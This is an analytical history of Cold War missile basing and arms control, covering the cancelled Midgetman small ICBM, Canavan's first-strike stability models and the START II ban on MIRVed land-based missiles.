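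Collins estimated that the Soviet Union had about 6,200 ICBM warheads and 2,100 submarine warheads ready to launch in 1987. The ICBMs could not have destroyed 90 percent of the force in any of these cases. The submarine missiles were more dangerous per warhead because they left the launchers less time. If the launchers could withstand only 30 pounds per square inch, 2,100 warheads would have covered nearly half of the 10,000 square miles. But this would have used every ready submarine warhead, leaving none for the bomber bases. The United States would also have known from the explosions that it was under attack while its silos were still intact.

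With no warning at all, the launchers' survival would depend on where they were based. GAO reported that launchers roaming the southwestern reservations would normally be spread over 4,000 square miles. By the same arithmetic, destroying 90 percent of them would take about 1,600 warheads, or between three and four for each missile, so the attacker would still use more warheads than it destroyed. Launchers parked beside Minuteman silos would be no safer than the silos, because the warheads aimed at the silos would destroy them too. Choosing the cheaper plan therefore meant losing the protection that did not depend on warning. GAO noted that silos had been able to survive without warning, at least while Soviet missiles were inaccurate.

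### Dependence on Soviet limits

The small missile's survival depended as much on the size of the Soviet force as on warning. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman who had helped win votes for the Commission's package, said in 1983 that a barrage could destroy the small missiles even if they were scattered over all the military reservations. He wanted START to limit throw-weight, the total weight that a side's missiles can carry. Harold Brown, President Carter's former defense secretary, told the Senate that with existing Soviet forces and treaties Midgetman was "not an answer to the vulnerability problem" by itself. The MX shelters had also depended on the Soviet Union limiting its forces.

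The Congressional Budget Office calculated how many of the 500 small missiles would survive a Soviet barrage in 1996 after less than 30 minutes' warning. About 220 would survive if the Soviet Union kept to limits like those of SALT II, but fewer than 65 if it expanded to about 21,000 warheads, which the CIA thought possible without a maximum effort.

In the second case, the attack would have destroyed 435 warheads and left only 65. But it would have used about 8,500 Soviet warheads, some 40 percent of the arsenal, to destroy about 3 percent of the American total. The budget analysts doubted that Soviet planners would think this a good use of their weapons. Their doubt is reasonable if the missile's purpose was to make an attack unattractive. But the Commission also wanted a force that could retaliate if the Soviet Union ever learnt to find submarines, and 65 warheads might be too few for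 that, however many the attacker had used to destroy the rest.

The same study compared three ways of ensuring that at least 250 warheads would survive an attack by the larger Soviet force. The United States could buy 1,436 more missiles for about $73 billion. It could put two warheads on half of the original 500 missiles and buy another 593 two-warhead missiles, for about $30 billion. Or it could move half of the original missiles to the area around the Minuteman bases, roughly doubling the dispersal area, for about $2 billion. Using more land forces the attacker to use more warheads, while adding missiles to the same area leaves the surviving share at 13 percent and lets each explosion destroy more of them.

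If the land was available, this was a strong reply to the claim that the Soviet Union could cheaply overwhelm the system. GAO expected that finding the land would be difficult and slow. The southwestern plan needed parts of six military installations that had other uses, and some of them were biologically or archaeologically sensitive. In an attack, the launchers would also drive off the bases into the surrounding countryside, and GAO put the total area they might use at 28,000 square miles.

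### The price of one warhead per missile

Ten single-warhead missiles need ten launchers, ten guidance systems and far more people than one ten-warhead missile. In 1983 the Defense Department estimated that 1,000 mobile small missiles would cost $107 billion over 20 years. In 1985 GAO estimated that a force of 500 would cost $44 billion in 1982 dollars and need about 20,000 people to operate, maintain and guard it, or 40 per warhead. Unarmoured launchers would have cost about the same, but they would have had to spread out much more widely and would have needed 34,000 people.

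Submarines were a cheaper way to keep warheads safe. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 1983 that nine more Tridents would cost $33.9 billion to build and operate for 20 years. But more submarines could not protect the United States if the Soviet Union discovered a way to make submarines vulnerable, and the Commission had given protection against that risk as one of the main reasons for keeping ICBMs.

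The comparison with the MX was more damaging. In the mid-1980s the Air Force proposed to put 50 more MX missiles on trains, which would stay on military bases in peacetime and move onto the national railways in a crisis. These 50 missiles would carry 500 warheads, as many as the small missiles. The Congressional Budget Office's *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (1987) estimated how many warheads from each force would be able to retaliate after an attack. The next table divides the 15-year costs that Collins gives by those estimates.

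| | 500 small missiles | 50 MX missiles on trains |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over 15 years, in 1988 dollars | $46.1 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Warheads able to retaliate after a long warning | 405 | 405 |
| Cost of each | $114 million | $29 million |
| Warheads able to retaliate after 30 minutes' warning or less | 243 | 20 |
| Cost of each | $190 million | $595 million |

With hours of warning, the trains would provide the same retaliation as the small missiles for about a quarter of the price. In a surprise attack, they would still be on their bases, where 200 to 400 warheads could destroy 90 percent of them. Each surviving warhead would then have cost three times as much as one on a small missile. The choice depended on how likely a surprise attack seemed. The budget analysts thought an attack after a period of tension was more likely. Collins agreed, and argued that governments with nuclear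 weapons would take signs of danger more seriously than Stalin had before the German invasion of 1941. But he thought it dangerous to leave so many of the country's best warheads exposed to a small attack, especially if submarines ever became vulnerable.

Collins also pointed out that in a barrage the number of warheads on each missile makes no difference in itself. Suppose that 50 ten-warhead missiles and 500 single-warhead missiles are equally hard and evenly spread over the same area. An explosion that covers one percent of the area will destroy, on average, half of a ten-warhead missile or five single-warhead ones, so the owner loses five warheads either way. The small missile's advantage came from a launcher light enough to leave the road and strong enough to resist blast. Carrying a single warhead made such a launcher possible, but it did not give the attacker a poor exchange ratio,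 as it would have in a silo.

Mobile missiles with a single warhead still had some advantages. If spies or satellites found one launcher, the owner would lose one warhead instead of ten. Cheating on a treaty would also be less rewarding. Collins calculated that a country with 500 warheads on either system would need about 55 secret MX missiles to threaten 2,000 hardened targets, but more than 550 secret small ones.

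Even so, he concluded that the trains could do most of what the Commission had wanted from Midgetman, and at much lower cost. He recommended continuing to develop the small missile but building it more slowly. His view carries some weight because he was an officer who had spent three years working on the missile's launcher.

### Cancellation

The Air Force had planned to spend $2.2 billion in 1989 on developing Midgetman, the small missile, but in February 1988 Reagan asked Congress for only $200 million. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (1988) examined how much funding the project would need to continue until the next president could decide its future. President Bush kept both Midgetman and the plan to base missiles on trains. The first Midgetman to fly, in May 1989, went off course, and controllers destroyed it. The second flew successfully in April 1991.

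By then the Cold War was ending, and the case for the missile had changed. In March 1990 the United States had offered to negotiate over removing multiple warheads from land-based missiles, and in July 1991 it signed the START treaty with the Soviet Union. That September, GAO's *ICBM Modernization* reported that the Defense Department was reconsidering its plan to deploy the small missile in 1997, because the threat had receded and mobile missiles were expensive to buy and operate. The planned budget would not have paid for deployment by 1997 anyway.

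On 27 September 1991 Bush cancelled the mobile version and the MX trains. The Air Force could still have put the small missile in silos, but it already had 450 single-warhead Minuteman IIs in silos. Bush ended the programme in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved.

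## What stability models found about warheads per missile, 1986 to 1997

The debate over the small missile had shown that an attack could be a poor exchange for the attacker and still leave the other side with few warheads. In the 1980s analysts tried to combine such results into one index of how much a government would gain by striking first. The index divides a government's losses if it strikes first by its losses if it strikes second. A value of 1 would mean that striking first brings no advantage, and lower values mean a stronger incentive to strike first. In Glasser's hypothetical case, where striking first halves the number of American dead, the index is 0.5.

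The best-known work of this kind came from Glenn Kent at RAND. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, asked whether the superpowers could build the missile defences President Reagan wanted without passing through a period in which either had a great incentive to strike. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, turned to offensive weapons and compared the consequences of striking first with those of waiting and risking an enemy first strike. Kent and Thaler (1989), in *First-Strike Stability*, defined such stability by how each superpower perceives the other's motives, so a government with no wish to attack can still reduce stability if its rival doubts its intentions.

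The stability models' results were less alarming than the debate over the window of vulnerability. In 1988 Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the forces of the time, although the Soviet Union still had hundreds of heavily MIRVed missiles in silos. They warned that cutting the number of weapons would do little good by itself and might do harm, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler called first-strike stability "currently robust" and thought that nationwide defences would generally weaken it.

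In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, a 1991 talk from the Livermore weapons laboratory, Chrzanowski called these studies a "cottage industry" whose main lesson, the importance of survivable basing, was self-evident. None of this work shows how much the number of warheads on each missile matters by itself. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory examined that question separately in 1997.

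### Canavan's model

Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, gave each side the same force of M missiles with m warheads each, all of them open to attack. The attacker aims a fraction f of its warheads at the enemy's missiles. It aims the rest at "value targets", which in later work he described as military ones such as airfields and ports. The first strike on value targets is therefore

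F = (1 − f)mM

Each enemy silo receives fm warheads on average. If p is the kill probability and q = 1 − p, the share of silos that survive is roughly q^(fm). The victim fires everything it has left at the attacker's value targets, so the second strike is

S = mMq^(fm)

To estimate damage, Canavan then gave each side 1,000 value targets and assumed that F warheads destroy a share of them equal to 1 − e^(−kF), where k is 1/1,000. Each additional warhead destroys fewer targets than the last, so 100 warheads destroy about 95 targets, but 1,000 destroy only about 632.

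A government in this model dislikes two things, losing its own targets and leaving the enemy's standing. The weight L sets how much it minds the latter. If L is 0, it cares only about its own losses. If L is 1, it regrets an enemy target left standing as much as one of its own destroyed. The costs of striking first and of striking second are

C1 = [1 − e^(−kS) + Le^(−kF)] ÷ (1 + L)

C2 = [1 − e^(−kF) + Le^(−kS)] ÷ (1 + L)

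and the stability index is C1 ÷ C2. The weighted sum comes from Kent and DeValk. Canavan conceded that the two kinds of damage fall on different parties, so adding them is not "formally a sound basis for decisions" by either.

Subtracting C2 from C1 leaves e^(−kF) − e^(−kS), whatever the value of L. The index is therefore 1 when F equals S, and below 1 when the first strike puts more warheads on value targets than the retaliation does. Changing L can move the index closer to or further from 1, but not across it. American analysts also used the difference between the two costs as an index, and Canavan reported that it generally agreed with the ratio. Some Russian analysts used C2 alone, and he found that this gave strongly different results.

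### A thousand missiles on each side

Canavan found that when each side has 1,000 three-warhead missiles and p is 0.6, an attacker minimizes its own cost by aiming about 70 percent of its warheads at the enemy's missiles. That sends 2,100 warheads against 1,000 silos and leaves 900 for value targets. About 146 missiles survive and retaliate with about 440 warheads. The first striker loses 35 percent of its value targets and the second striker loses 59 percent. The index is about 0.6.

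If every missile carries one warhead, each warhead aimed at an enemy missile prevents the launch of only 0.6 of a warhead on average. In Canavan's model, the attacker therefore does best by aiming only about 25 percent of its force at missiles and 750 warheads at value targets. The victim retaliates with about 795 warheads, and the index is slightly above 1.

This change of plan reduces the benefit of de-MIRVing in the model. When Canavan let the attacker choose the best plan each time, the index reached 1 only for single-warhead missiles. With L at 0.6, his formulas give about 0.9 for two-warhead missiles, so removing the third warhead brings most of the gain in the index and removing the second brings the rest. If the attacker went on aiming 70 percent of its warheads at missiles however few warheads it had, which a sensible attacker would not do, the index would reach 1 at about two warheads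 per missile and about 1.4 at one.

The note defines f inconsistently. The equations and the caption to one of the graphs define it as the share aimed at missiles, but the text describing the first two graphs treats it as the share aimed at value targets. Only the first definition fits the results. With 70 percent aimed at missiles, F and S are equal at about 1.9 warheads per missile, close to the two that Canavan reports for his first graph. If 60 percent were aimed at value targets, as the text says, they would be equal at 1.4.

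The survival formula causes a more serious problem. It works tolerably when each silo receives two or more warheads, but it can also assign a silo a fraction of a warhead, which is impossible. If 250 warheads are each aimed at a different silo out of 1,000, they destroy 150 silos and 850 survive. The formula treats this as a quarter of a warhead per silo, and q^(0.25) gives only 795 survivors. Roberts had found the same kind of mistake in other published calculations.

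Correcting the formula strengthens Canavan's conclusion. Against single-warhead missiles, the index for the same attack rises from 1.04 to about 1.09. With the correction, the index can never fall below 1 for two equal forces of this kind, however accurate the missiles. Each warhead diverted from value targets reduces the first strike by one and the retaliation by at most one, so F cannot exceed S. The uncorrected formula can put the index below 1 when missiles are accurate. If p is 0.8 and 30 percent of the warheads are aimed at missiles, it gives 617 warheads for retaliation against 700 in the first strike, but the correct number for retaliation is 760. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, used the correct expression.

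### Why a hundred missiles look stable

Canavan's most surprising finding was that as he cut each side from 900 missiles to 100, the index for three-warhead missiles rose to within about 10 percent of the index for single-warhead ones. A reader could conclude that multiple warheads stop mattering once arsenals are small enough.

He did not state the value of L he used for most of these results, but the attacks he found to be best imply a value between about 0.6 and 0.7. The next table applies his formulas to those attacks with three values of L.

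| Force on each side | Share aimed at missiles | First strike on value targets | Retaliation | Index, L = 0 | Index, L = 0.6 | Index, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 three-warhead missiles | 0.70 | 900 | 438 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 single-warhead missiles | 0.25 | 750 | 795 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 three-warhead missiles | 0.55 | 135 | 66 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 100 single-warhead missiles | 0.30 | 70 | 76 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

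L makes almost no difference with 1,000 missiles but determines the result with 100 three-warhead missiles. In the latter case, the index for a government that cares only about its own losses is 0.51, worse than with 1,000 missiles. Striking first rather than second would still roughly halve its losses, from about 13 percent of its value targets to 6 percent.

The index rises with L because 100 missiles cannot do much harm to 1,000 targets. Each side leaves most of the enemy's targets standing, whoever strikes first, and this counts as a cost in the model. When L is 0.6, this cost makes up 89 percent of the total cost of striking first and 82 percent of the total cost of striking second. Adding a large and nearly equal amount to both totals moves their ratio towards 1. How close the ratio gets to 1 therefore depends mainly on how much a government minds not having destroyed its enemy.

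Canavan was inconsistent about how much L matters. In February 1997, after testing forces of 1,000 three-warhead missiles, he called stability "relatively insensitive" to L, though he noted that it mattered more for smaller forces. By August, in *Limits on Linearity of Missile Allocation Optimization* (1997), he called the sensitivity "significant". In *Analysis of Sequential Exchanges Between Vulnerable Forces*, he studied repeated strikes between two forces of 100 three-warhead missiles and called L the dominant parameter. Neither side attacked at any stage when both had an L below 1, but when both were above 1, they used up their missiles on each other's value targets.

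The table keeps each attack fixed as L changes, but a government that cared only about its own losses would aim all its warheads at the enemy's missiles. With 300 warheads it could reduce the retaliation to about 19 and lose only 2 percent of its value targets. If it waited for an enemy who attacked as in the table, it would lose 13 percent, so its index would be about 0.15. With single-warhead missiles the same government would face about 40 warheads if it struck first and 70 if it waited, for an index of about 0.58. Cautious governments that fear aggressive enemies are common enough, and for them the index values for the two kinds of missile do not converge, and even single-warhead missiles leave some reason to strike first.

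The finding also depends on the length of the target list. The formulas use only the size of the force relative to the list, so 100 three-warhead missiles against 100 value targets give the same index, 0.61, as 1,000 against 1,000. Canavan pointed out that cutting missiles has the same effect as adding targets. Analysts disagreed on the number of targets. Chrzanowski used a list of about 6,000 Soviet installations from a 1988 study by Michael May, George Bing and John Steinbruner. About 4,600 of them were neither silos nor launch control centres. With 4,600 value targets instead of 1,000 and the silos unchanged, the same attack by 1,000 three-warhead missiles gives an index of about 0.8 when L is 0.6.

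The result for large forces is much more robust than the result for small ones because it hardly changes with L. The small-force result gives little support to the idea that a country with 100 missiles can safely put three warheads on each.

### What submarines do to the index

So far every missile has been open to attack. In his August note, Canavan added N missiles that an attacker cannot destroy, such as those on submarines at sea, with n warheads each. If Q is the share of silos that survive, the second strike becomes

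S = QmM + nN

The attacker can use its own survivable missiles in the first strike as well, which gives it more warheads to aim at silos.

If each side adds 1,000 survivable warheads to its 1,000 three-warhead missiles, with L at 0.6 and p still at 0.6, the attacker does best to aim about 1,860 of its 4,000 warheads at value targets and the rest at silos. It destroys about 86 percent of the silo missiles, much as before. But the retaliation rises from about 440 warheads to about 1,420, and the index rises from about 0.6 to 0.86. The side that strikes first now loses 76 percent of its value targets, and the side that strikes second loses 84 percent. Adding warheads on submarines therefore leaves silos just as attractive a target to a side that has already decided on war, but it makes the war nearly as destructive for that side as for its opponent.

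This is probably why Kent and his colleagues found so little instability in forces full of MIRVs. Chrzanowski reasoned the same way about the 200 to 250 multiple-warhead missiles he expected the Soviet Union to keep in silos through the 1990s. They would hold 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in very few targets, and he called them the most serious first-strike problem of the decade, if only by comparison. Moscow might be tempted to fire them early for fear of losing them. But destroying them all would not spare the United States much damage, so he thought Moscow had little reason to expect an attack.

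The protection depends on the ratio of survivable warheads to the rest. In his 2001 paper, Canavan gave each side 500 missiles in silos and 250 survivable submarine missiles carrying two warheads each, and raised p to 0.8. When each silo missile carried one warhead, half of all the warheads were survivable and the index was about 1. When each silo missile carried three, only a quarter of the warheads were survivable and the index fell to about 0.6.

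Real submarine forces also spent much of their time in port. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas 2001), a Sandia National Laboratories paper drafted in 1998, reported that the United States then had 630 of its 3,456 submarine warheads on alert. Russia nominally had 1,504 of 2,272, but this included boats tied up at their piers, and reports at the time suggested that only two Russian submarines were regularly at sea. Karas counted the boats in port as vulnerable and thought they added to the pressure on Russia to launch early. In Canavan's terms, surviving Russian warheads make an American first strike costly, so the American index depended on Russia's submarine force, the weaker of the two.

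The models more consistently support replacing vulnerable warheads with survivable ones than spreading the vulnerable ones over more silos. *Stability of alert survivable forces during reductions*, a 1998 Los Alamos report, found that this replacement could lower costs and increase stability even between aggressive opponents.

### Whether a low index would bring a war

An index below 1 means that striking first is better than striking second, but not necessarily better than staying at peace. In 2001 Canavan added the cost of not fighting to the comparison. A government that stays at peace loses none of its own targets but destroys none of the enemy's, so its cost is L ÷ (1 + L), or 0.375 when L is 0.6.

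In the model with 500 silo missiles and 250 survivable ones, striking first was worse than peace until each silo missile carried about 3.5 warheads. At three warheads, neither side would attack, although the index was already about 0.6. Above 3.5, a government would attack if it were certain of going first, but neither could be certain. At five warheads per missile, the loss was 0.33 from striking first and 0.74 from striking second. A government would then prefer a crisis to peace only if it believed it had at least an 88 percent chance of striking first.

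This is reassuring about governments deciding whether to start a crisis, but less so about governments already in one. In Canavan's game, a government that expects its rival to strike at the next opportunity no longer expects peace, so it compares the outcome of striking first with the outcome of striking second. He noted that it could easily misjudge this, since it has to guess at its rival's aims and what its rival stands to lose. As in Glasser's example, more warheads on each missile then widen the gap between the two outcomes.

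The stability index is a poor guide to the danger of war because it rises as governments become more willing to fight. If the weight L is 0, the model's government sees no disadvantage in peace and would never choose to start a war. If L is 0.6, which Canavan called "moderately aggressive", it would accept the loss of six of its own targets to destroy ten of the enemy's. By his formulas, such a government with 100 three-warhead missiles would slightly prefer striking first to peace, even though the index is as high as 0.86. The convergence at 100 missiles depends on the index rising with L.

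### When one side puts warheads back

Chrzanowski suggested that in the far future each side might have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in 1,000 silos. Such missiles would be poor targets, but he did not think the arrangement would last, because one side could break the treaty, reload its silos or cheat. He therefore thought that taking warheads off the Minutemen was helpful but no substitute for a better way of basing missiles.

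Canavan studied a smaller version of this problem in August 1997. Each side began with 100 silo missiles and 100 survivable ones, each with one warhead. One country then added warheads to its silo missiles in steps until each carried five, which raised its total from 200 warheads to 600. Its own index dropped at first and then changed little, but its rival's fell steadily.

With L at 0.5, the value he used, the rival's index falls from slightly above 1 to about 0.8. The country that uploaded now has 500 warheads in 100 silos, so its rival does best to aim all 200 of its own warheads at those silos. If the rival waits, about 500 warheads fall on its value targets, compared with 100 to 130 before the uploading. The country that kept to one warhead per missile therefore has the stronger incentive to strike first. *Stability issues in reconstitution by weapon addition* (1997), a Los Alamos report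 on the same question, also found that uploading by one side reduced first-strike stability.

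## The START II ban and its failure, 1990 to 2002

A country that keeps one warhead on each missile takes a risk unless its rival does the same, so de-MIRVing called for a treaty. American officials sketched one several years before proposing it to Moscow. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, President Reagan offered to abolish all ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union did not agree. Paul Nitze, who had compared large and small warheads for Congress in 1967, was by then Reagan's adviser on arms control. In *Alternative to Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*, a secret memorandum from later that month, he and Timbie suggested that each side keep a small force without any MIRVs, at sea or on land.

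The two officials wanted to allow several silos for every ICBM, a cheaper version of Carter's shelters. They also wanted to ban the deployment of missile defences, including the system around Moscow, because an advanced defence might defeat a force of only a few hundred warheads. Fourteen years later the Russian parliament insisted on a similar link between limits on missiles and limits on missile defences.

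### The 1990 offer

Brent Scowcroft, who had chaired the 1983 Commission, became national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush in 1989. That June, he advised Bush in *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* to hold back a concession on how a treaty would count bomber weapons and offer it later as a "sweetener" for a de-MIRVing proposal. The United States was then proposing to ban mobile missiles in START because it doubted that it could count Soviet ones, even though Bush had just decided to pay for two American ones, the MX on trains and Midgetman.

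On 22 February 1990 Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, the leading Democrat and Republican on military matters, warned Bush that neither missile would survive in Congress without a breakthrough in arms control. According to the U.S. State Department's *Preface* to its records of the START talks, this warning led Bush to make an offer to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, on 20 March. He proposed that START ban mobile missiles with multiple warheads and that a second treaty then eliminate all land-based MIRVed missiles.

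The first step required more of Moscow than of Washington, because the Soviet Union already had ten-warhead SS-24s on trains, while the American trains were only a plan that Congress might not fund. In *START Contingencies*, a State Department memorandum of April 1990, Robert Zoellick expected Moscow to refuse politely. He also saw a flaw in the fallback position of seeking the same ban in the next treaty, writing, "But why should they ban them after spending a few billion more rubles?"

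At their summit in June, Bush and Gorbachev agreed only that future talks would seek to reduce "the concentration of warheads on strategic delivery vehicles as a whole". The phrase "as a whole" covered submarine missiles, which the American offer had left out. Scowcroft then considered asking for a firmer promise on de-MIRVing in return for accepting the limits already agreed on the SS-18. Arnold Kanter told him in *Your September 19 Meeting on START* that other officials disliked the idea because it would reopen the summit statement. Kanter called this a "silly argument", but also reported that Soviet negotiators would accept no more limits on the SS-18 in START, since the existing ones were already drawing criticism at home.

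START therefore had no MIRV ban when the two presidents signed it in July 1991. It halved the number of SS-18s to 154, but the United States planned to cut its ICBM silos from 1,000 to 550. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) calculated that the number of SS-18 warheads per American silo would fall only from 3.08 to 2.8, still enough to send two to every silo.

### Yeltsin's larger offer

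On 27 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia proposed to Bush that both countries give up every MIRVed missile, on land and at sea, and cut their forces to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads. In his letter, which Baker, Bush's secretary of state, quotes in his memoirs, Yeltsin called MIRVs "the root of evil". The next day Bush announced his own plan, which would ban multiple warheads only on land-based missiles, leave each side with about 4,700 warheads, and reduce the number on American submarines by a third.

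The difference between the plans mattered greatly to the United States because its eighteen Trident submarines, with 24 missiles each, could carry 3,456 warheads at eight per missile but only 432 at one per missile. Baker thought Yeltsin's plan would upset the balance of bombers, ICBMs and submarines on which American deterrence had rested for decades. At Camp David on 1 February, Yeltsin repeated his offer and Bush declined it.

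Savranskaya and Blanton (2023), in *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992*, present this as American reluctance to accept a far-reaching Russian proposal. The records they published also give reason to doubt that Yeltsin could have carried the proposal out. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the former Soviet forces, told Baker on 29 January that parity meant the United States would emphasize sea-based weapons and Russia land-based ones. He complained that the United States would keep too many submarine warheads, but he did not press for a ban on them. Officers had recently accused him of betraying the army, and any plan to remove Russia's main weapons would have had to overcome their resistance.

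The compromise left MIRVs on submarines but cut their number further. The Pentagon resisted because the lower totals would not cover its list of targets. Baker told Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, and General Colin Powell that Russia was offering "zero MIRVed ICBMs, and without eliminating MIRVed SLBMs", and that they could not lose this offer for the sake of a higher total. On 17 June 1992 Bush and Yeltsin agreed to ban MIRVed ICBMs and limit each side to 3,500 warheads, with no more than 1,750 on submarines.

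Two obstacles remained. The first was the 280 MIRVed ICBMs in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. START could not take effect until those two countries and Belarus had settled what would happen to the weapons they had inherited, and START II could not take effect before START. The three countries promised in May 1992 to give up the weapons, but START did not enter into force until December 1994. The second obstacle was the cost to Russia of replacing its silos and missiles. In the autumn of 1992 Russia asked to keep some of them, and in December the United States agreed. Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993, seventeen days before Bush left office.

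### What each side could keep

The treaty set limits in two phases. The first was to end seven years after START took effect, which made the deadline 5 December 2001.

| Most warheads allowed on each side | End of phase one | 1 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| All long-range weapons | 4,250 | 3,500 |
| Submarine missiles | 2,160 | 1,750 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 1,200 | 0 |
| Heavy ICBMs (the SS-18) | 650 | 0 |

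The treaty set the final limits as ranges, 3,000 to 3,500 warheads in total and 1,700 to 1,750 on submarines, but only the upper figures were binding. After the second phase, neither side could produce, test, acquire or deploy an ICBM with more than one warhead. The deadline for that phase would move up to the end of 2000 if the two governments agreed in time on American help with dismantling Russian weapons.

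The U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) explains that a warhead was "a unit of account" under both START treaties. Each missile counted as carrying the number of warheads assigned to its type, so a country could make a MIRVed missile legal only if the rules allowed it to lower that number. START had let each side remove at most 1,250 warheads in this way. START II lifted that limit and let each side take up to four warheads off a missile.

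Under this rule, a Minuteman III with three warheads could be reduced to one and stay in its silo. The MX and the SS-24 carried ten each and would still have had six after the maximum reduction, so both types had to be eliminated. The SS-19 carried six and would have needed to lose five, so the December concession allowed Russia to remove five warheads from 105 of its 170 SS-19s. The treaty forbade downloading the SS-18 and required Russia to destroy each missile and its launch canister or use the missile for a space launch.

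Under START II, Russia had to destroy 64 of the 154 SS-18 silos that START left it, but could keep the other 90 if it made them too small for an SS-18. It would fill the bottom five metres of each silo with concrete and fit a ring no more than 2.9 metres wide near the top. Russia could then install only a missile in a canister no wider than 2.5 metres. Defence Minister Pavel Grachev promised in a letter to Cheney that this would be a single-warhead missile of the SS-25 type, a commitment that was politically but not legally binding.

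### What inspectors could check

In 1970 Moscow refused to let foreign inspectors into its missile bases, and flight tests were the only good evidence of MIRVs. By 1993 it had accepted inspections under two other treaties. START provided for thirteen kinds of inspection, and START II added four. Americans could watch Russia destroy SS-18s, examine the converted silos, and make four more visits a year to count the warheads on the missiles inside them. Each side could also inspect the weapon bays of the other's bombers.

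Flight tests still helped with verification, because START required the two countries to exchange recordings of the signals that test missiles send back, and once the ban took effect any ICBM test with several reentry vehicles would be a violation. A country also received credit for downloaded ICBMs only after it had downloaded every one at a base, so an inspector did not have to work out which missiles there were supposed to carry one warhead.

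The Senate Foreign Relations Committee judged that Russia would find it very hard to put SS-18s back secretly. Russia would need a hidden stock of them, and would have to rebuild the silos, move the missiles in and fuel them without anyone noticing. The committee worried more about the SS-25, because intelligence agencies had always had trouble counting mobile missiles, and about work on the converted silos after the inspectors had left. It also worried about the SS-19, because START II did not require Russia to replace the missile's six-warhead bus, so Russia could quickly return 525 warheads to the 105 missiles. William Perry, the defense secretary in 1995, had testified that cheating would have to add "many hundreds" of warheads to matter militarily, and the SS-19s alone might have added enough.

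### Russia's objection

Yeltsin had complained from the beginning that a ban on land-based MIRVs fell mainly on Russia, which kept most of its warheads on ICBMs. The next table gives Congressional Research Service estimates, printed by the committee, of how many warheads each side would have had with START alone and with START II.

| Warheads on | United States, START | United States, START II | Russia, START | Russia, START II |
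|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,444 | 500 | 2,800 | 805 |
| Submarine missiles | 3,456 | 1,680 | 2,096 | 1,712 |
| Bombers | 4,504 | 1,260 | 1,888 | 744 |
| Total | 9,404 | 3,440 | 6,784 | 3,261 |

The United States agreed to give up more warheads than Russia. Its total would fall by 63 percent and Russia's by 52 percent. It would also halve its submarine warheads, which Bush had first offered to cut by a third. But more than half of the Russian reduction would come from ICBMs, compared with about a sixth of the American one.

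The United States could also make most of its cuts by taking warheads off missiles and switching bombers to conventional weapons, while Russia had to scrap its SS-18s and SS-24s, some of them fairly new, and then buy replacements if it wanted to match the American total. The estimate of 805 Russian ICBM warheads assumes 700 SS-25 missiles, about twice as many as Russia had in 1994. Linton Brooks, an American negotiator, told the Senate that the cheapest course for Russia would be to keep its newest MIRVed missiles and throw away "all that expensive single warhead mobile stuff and all those submarines". Brooks was arguing for the treaty, because without one falling budgets would not lead Russia to a stable force, but the expense he described also explains why many Russians disliked it.

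Downloading, or removing some of a missile's warheads, was a further grievance. The treaty forbade putting the warheads back, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice. The United States planned to have 336 Trident missiles with five warheads each instead of eight, which left room for 1,008 more. Its 500 Minuteman IIIs could carry another 1,000 if it kept the old buses, as the committee urged. Russia's planned submarine missiles would already be full, so it could add only 525 warheads, all on its SS-19s. The committee was alarmed by those 525, but it considered the spare room on the Tridents a safeguard against Russian cheating.

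American negotiators had also objected when the Soviet Union wanted to benefit from downloading. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Edward Rowny, who advised Reagan and Bush on arms control, described the Soviet plan to count the SS-24 as carrying five warheads instead of ten as a ploy to keep the extra weapons. The Russians used the same reasoning when they complained about the Tridents.

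### Submarines as targets and as weapons

In his message to the Senate, Bush called the American submarine force "stabilizing". The usual argument was that an enemy could not find the submarines to target them. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that eliminating MIRVed ICBMs would add greatly to crisis stability.

Trident submarines in port, however, would be concentrated targets, with 120 warheads on each boat and the boats at a handful of piers. The committee assumed that about 65 percent of the planned 1,680 Trident warheads would survive a first strike, so an attacker could destroy nearly 590, more than all 500 American silos would hold.

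Russia had a worse problem, because START II would have spread out its warheads on land but left more than a third of its whole force on six very large submarines that it could seldom afford to send on patrol. The estimate for its submarines under the treaty included 1,200 warheads on these six boats, each carrying 200 warheads on 20 SS-N-20 missiles. Karas reported that only two Russian submarines of any kind were thought to be regularly at sea in the late 1990s. A boat at its pier with 200 warheads would have been worth as much to an attacker as twenty SS-18s and much easier to destroy, although even one of the six at sea could have retaliated with 200 warheads.

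The American argument also left out the threat that Tridents posed to Russian silos. Under START II, the United States would have kept the Trident II while Russia gave up the SS-18, which the committee described as the only Russian missile believed able to destroy hardened targets. If Russia had put its silo-based missiles only in the 90 converted silos and the 105 SS-19 silos, the United States could have aimed two warheads at each silo using 390 of its 1,680 submarine warheads. That would have been a poor exchange, but it would have left the United States with nearly 1,300 submarine warheads. Russian planners had reason to regard the Tridents as first-strike weapons, although halving the number of warheads on them reduced the threat.

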